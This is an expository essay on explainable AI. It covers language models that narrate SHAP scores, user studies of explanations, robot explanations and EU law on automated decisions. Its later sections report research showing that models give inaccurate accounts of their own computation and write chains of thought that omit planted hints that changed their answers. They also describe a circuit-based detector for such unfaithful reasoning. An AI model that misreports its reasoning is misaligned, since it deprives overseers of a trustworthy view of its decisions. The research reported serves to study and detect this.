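Suppose a model predicts whether a player on a football team will win the Man of the Match award, and SHAP gives the team's fouls a negative score. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) gives an example of how a language model might narrate this: the many fouls lowered the team's chances "because aggressive play is generally not appreciated in football".

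Only the first half of that sentence comes from the table, which lists each feature's name, value and score but contains nothing about what anyone appreciates. The prediction model might instead have learned that losing teams commit more fouls and seldom win the award, and either reason fits the score. A language model that reads a robot's logs, as HEXAR's did, at least has a record of what failed, whereas a table of scores contains no events.

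Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues instructed a language model to suggest why each feature could have contributed to the output. Earlier, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 for a plausible, fluent story about why the model being explained could have made its prediction.

To check a narrative, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues use a second language model to extract four things about each feature: its rank, the sign of its effect, its value and any assumption about why it matters. Software can compare the first three with the table. For the assumption, they try perplexity, which measures how unlikely a language model finds a text:

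$$PPL = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given the tokens before it, and $N$ is the number of tokens. Two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 have a perplexity of 4. "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

Perplexity may detect absurd assumptions, but it can't show whether the prediction model relied on a sensible one. The statement about aggressive play would pass a perplexity check even if the model had instead learned about losing teams.

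### Plausible falsehoods

Language models also get the table wrong. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, asked five models to explain unfavourable predictions about loan applicants, employees, students and law school applicants, with 100 people in each group. Each prompt contained the person's profile and the three features with the largest SHAP values. The percentages below are averages over the four groups.

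| Language model | Values correct | Signs correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of the sign errors, the narrative presented something that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the bad result. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements plausible falsehoods. In the employee data, the scores showed that one to five years of work experience was always favourable. GPT-4o mini presented it as unfavourable in 37 of 39 cases, giving the plausible reason that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment".

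GPT-4o mini gave the right sign for the most important feature to 70% of men but only 37% of women. Among the women, 53% had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. The model was also less accurate for younger employees, and relabelling them as older hardly changed its accuracy, so the errors came from other values in their profiles and not from their stated age.

Some narratives included an invented reason for assigning a student to remedial classes because the table contained none. For a third of the students, all three top features pointed towards passing. The hypothetical school assigned remedial classes to anyone whose predicted chance of failing exceeded 10%, so a student could be assigned to them despite having three favourable features. The prompt included this threshold, but narratives from two of the language models still described favourable features as risks,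 and told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

Other narratives attributed the result to a feature that the prediction model had never received. The prompts stated that the prediction model did not use the students' health. When Van den Bulck and colleagues changed the health label from good to bad, the share of GPT-4o mini's narratives that mentioned health rose from 2% to 44%. In nearly half of its mentions of poor health, GPT-4o mini claimed that health affected the result.

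*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) adds a checker to catch such errors. It extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the narrative and compares them with the SHAP table. A critic then sends the narrator corrections, such as changing a positive influence to a negative one. The critic can follow fixed rules because the table contains the right answers.

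Better language models and automatic checks may largely solve the problem of copying the table correctly, but not the problem with the fouls. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's 98.6% result, a sign counts as correct whatever reason the narrative gives for it, and a checker that has only the scores can't verify that reason.

### Convincing but not always useful

In one of Martens and colleagues' surveys, over 90% of respondents from the general public found narratives convincing. In another, people took the role of a bank employee and answered questions about credit decisions. They answered correctly significantly more often with a narrative than with a SHAP plot.

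This is good evidence that prose is easier to read than a plot, but weaker evidence that readers understood the credit model, because they could answer two of the questions without knowing how the model works. One asked for a summary of the explanation, and the other asked for a statement that matched it. A third question asked how the decision would change if two features rose or fell, which the scores alone don't determine.

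Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether narratives help with decisions. A model forecast one household's weekly electricity use, and language models narrated its SHAP values. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for human readers and made 2,730 judgments. They had the SHAP values in every comparison below.

| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
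|---|---|---|
| Estimate how wrong the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast responds to changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from corrupted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

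None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant, though the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The second experiment also tested narratives written for a different week, and accuracy with these was 45.8%. Average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.81 without a narrative to 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one, although the increase with the wrong one narrowly missed significance.

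The last row is more worrying. Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the past consumption figures so that winter weeks looked too low and summer weeks too high. When the narratives accurately described the resulting scores, the judges accepted 85% of these forecasts instead of 70%. They also accepted slightly more of the normal forecasts, so the narratives seem to have made the judges more trusting in general. People may react differently, and Lukassen and colleagues say tests with people are the necessary next step.

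### A model's account of its own steps

A model can explain its own decision without a table of scores, but it may not have access to its internal steps. When Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. The attribution graph instead showed separate paths for the last digit and the size of the sum.

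Claude describes a correct way to get 95, but not the steps it used internally. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from texts in which people explain it, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums. If so, its answer describes how people add. That is still useful to a pupil learning addition, but an engineer who wants to know why the model makes a mistake could look for a carrying step that doesn't exist.

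A model's self-explanations can also be inconsistent with each other. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examines language models that decide whether two records describe the same thing, such as two listings for one product. Each model gave its decision, a score for each feature and a counterfactual. For some models, the counterfactual often did not change the features with the highest scores.

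That mismatch doesn't prove that either explanation is false, since changing a low-scoring feature can be enough to alter a decision. The study also asked the models to describe precisely how they had calculated their scores. But any reply is another self-explanation that needs the same checking as the first.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text is more likely to have influenced the answer than Claude's account of how it did addition, because each new token depends on the text before it, and an explanation written afterwards can't have influenced the answer. But a model can also settle on an answer early and then write steps that lead to it.

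Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer by adding an influence themselves. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote reasoning to support it, without mentioning the pattern. In 2025 a team at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Both models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The results show that reasoning can look complete while leaving out something that changed the answer.

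Planted hints work because the researcher knows the cause in advance. When a question has no planted hint, the researcher can alter the model's reasoning by inserting a mistake, deleting steps or making the model answer early. If the answer stays the same, the altered steps may not have mattered. But the model might also have corrected the mistake or reached the answer by a second route, just as a network can compensate when a researcher switches off one of its components.

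Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, compare written reasoning with traced circuits. They studied Llama 3.1 8B in five steps:

1. Split the reasoning into sentences. In each, select a few tokens at which the model was uncertain and a different choice would have changed what followed.
2. Trace a small attribution graph for each sentence from these tokens.
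3. Turn each graph into a list of numbers with a trained neural network. Make a second list for the same sentence by averaging the model's activations at a middle layer and adjusting them so that the two lists are comparable.
4. Link the sentences into two networks, one for each kind of list, according to their order and similarity.
5. Measure the distance between the two networks, and classify the reasoning as unfaithful if the distance is above a threshold.

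The distance is

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \Bigl[\alpha\,(A_{ij} - A'_{kl})^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert x_i - x'_k \rVert^2\Bigr]\,\pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}$$

$x_i$ and $x'_k$ are the lists for sentences in the two networks, $A_{ij}$ and $A'_{kl}$ are the strengths of their links, and $\pi_{ik}$ is how strongly the method matches sentence $i$ with sentence $k$. The first term grows when the sentences depend on each other differently in the two networks, and the second grows when their contents differ. The setting $\alpha$ controls the balance between the two terms.

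Shen and colleagues trained the detector on reasoning that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. It matched the labels 69% to 78% of the time across four sets of questions, about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. A language model that judged only the text matched them 53% to 74% of the time. A test that made the model answer early varied the most between question sets, matching the labels 35% to 72% of the time.

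These figures measure how well the detector works, not how often reasoning is unfaithful. The labels are also a problem because the people who supplied them couldn't see the computation and looked instead for visible signs, such as steps that seem to justify an answer already chosen. The second list in step 3 comes from activations too, so the method never directly compares the meaning of a sentence with a circuit. The results show that circuits contain useful information about which reasoning people find suspicious, but not that the remaining reasoning is a true record of what the model did.

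Written reasoning is still a good source of hypotheses. If a model writes that it refused a loan because of the applicant's debts, someone can lower the debts in the input and run the model again. The explanation is trustworthy only if the second run supports it, however fluently it is written.

### What people learn from explanations

People often draw false conclusions from accurate scores. In 2021 Michael Chromik and colleagues gave non-technical users SHAP explanations of individual predictions in a spreadsheet-like display. They interviewed 40 people and tested another 107 online. The users had to work out how the model behaved in general, and they felt less sure that they understood it once their understanding was examined. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something until they have to explain it.

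Specialists make similar mistakes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists claims from published research that the scores don't support. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its score. This is badly wrong when a feature has a positive score but the output is already at its maximum, as in Kumar and colleagues' example.

Scores can also make decisions worse. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Sérgio Jesus and colleagues in which people were less accurate with LIME or SHAP explanations than with the raw data alone. In another 2021 study, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations led people to accept more of an AI system's wrong recommendations and did not improve the joint performance of person and system.

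Jasper van der Waa and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose insulin doses for meals using a decision-support system. Some received its advice with a rule, some with an example of a similar situation and some with no explanation. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, which fits Buijsman's argument that explanations need generalisations. But neither rules nor examples led to better doses, and both made people more likely to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

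In an early experiment, published in 2009, Brian Lim and colleagues compared several types of explanation with over 200 participants. People who learned why a system had acted as it did understood it better and trusted it more than people who learned why it hadn't done something else. So even if people want to know why one thing happened rather than another, as Miller claims, they may learn more from an explanation of what did happen.

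### A robot that answers "why?"

Robots can answer such questions during a task. Matarese, Rea and Sciutti (2023), in *How much informative is your XAI?*, designed an experiment in which a beginner runs a simulated nuclear power plant and can ask a robot what it would do next and why. The robot chooses its actions with a decision tree it learned by trial and error, so an accurate reason is always available. For example, it might suggest adding water to the steam generator because the water level is 25 or lower.

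An action usually depends on several such conditions, but the robot names only one. In the ordinary version, it picks the most important condition it hasn't mentioned yet. In the contrastive version, it predicts what the person was about to do and picks the condition that separates that action from its own suggestion.

The 2023 plan measures how informative the explanations are by the rules that a person has learned at the end:

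$$IP = a \sum_{j} \gamma_j\, \frac{\text{rules learned about feature } j}{\text{all rules about feature } j}$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy of the robot's decisions, and the weights $\gamma_j$ add up to 1. If the robot is always right and a person learns one of two rules about water and three of four about pressure, equal weights give 0.625. The measure assumes that a beginner has no other source, so everything the person learns counts as an effect of the explanations.

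Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2024), in *Let people fail!*, found that beginners can learn without an assistant. In their experiment, 22 people could question a humanoid robot, 22 could question a computer that spoke its answers, and 11 worked alone. Participants practiced for half an hour, then completed a ten-minute trial and a test. Those who worked alone scored significantly higher on the test than three of the four assisted groups. They did not clearly outscore the fourth group, which received ordinary explanations from the robot.

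The people without help acted faster during practice. They took more actions, produced more energy and damaged the plant more often. They probably learned from seeing the results of their actions, including the bad ones. An explanation such as "because the water level is 25 or lower" gives the condition for an action but not what would happen to the reactor without it. The experiment can't fully separate these effects, because asking questions also took time away from practice.

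Contrastive explanations didn't improve learning, but they made people act faster with the computer. After asking for a contrastive explanation, people followed the robot's suggestion 65% of the time and the computer's 47%. The groups were small, and the robot sessions took place in Italy and the computer sessions in Germany, so the robot's body may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, the result suggests that an explanation can be more persuasive without being more informative.

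Few experiments have tested goals as explanations. Matarese and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank Kaptein and colleagues in which adults preferred that a small humanoid robot explain its actions by its goals, while children had no clear preference. The adults' preference doesn't show that these explanations helped them predict the robot's behavior.

Direct comparisons between scores and process explanations are also scarce. Martens and colleagues compared scores with a narration of the same scores, van der Waa and colleagues compared rules with examples, and Matarese and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a condition from a tree. None of these studies gave one group a score and another group the rule or internal steps behind it. An experimenter could show half the participants "distance to person: 70%" and the other half the robot's speed curve. The second group would obviously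 be better at predicting the speed at another distance, so it would be more useful to test whether they were also better at noticing when the robot was about to make a mistake.

### What an explanation must contain by law

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what companies must tell people after an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check rated her as a poor risk. The court held that EU data protection law entitles her to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is closer to a counterfactual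 or a response curve than to a contribution score. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of a high-risk system's role in a decision, but Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that the article doesn't address differences in explanations between social groups. A fluent narrative that wrongly presented the woman's good record as a reason for refusal might well seem clear to her, but it would not describe the principles the company had actually applied.
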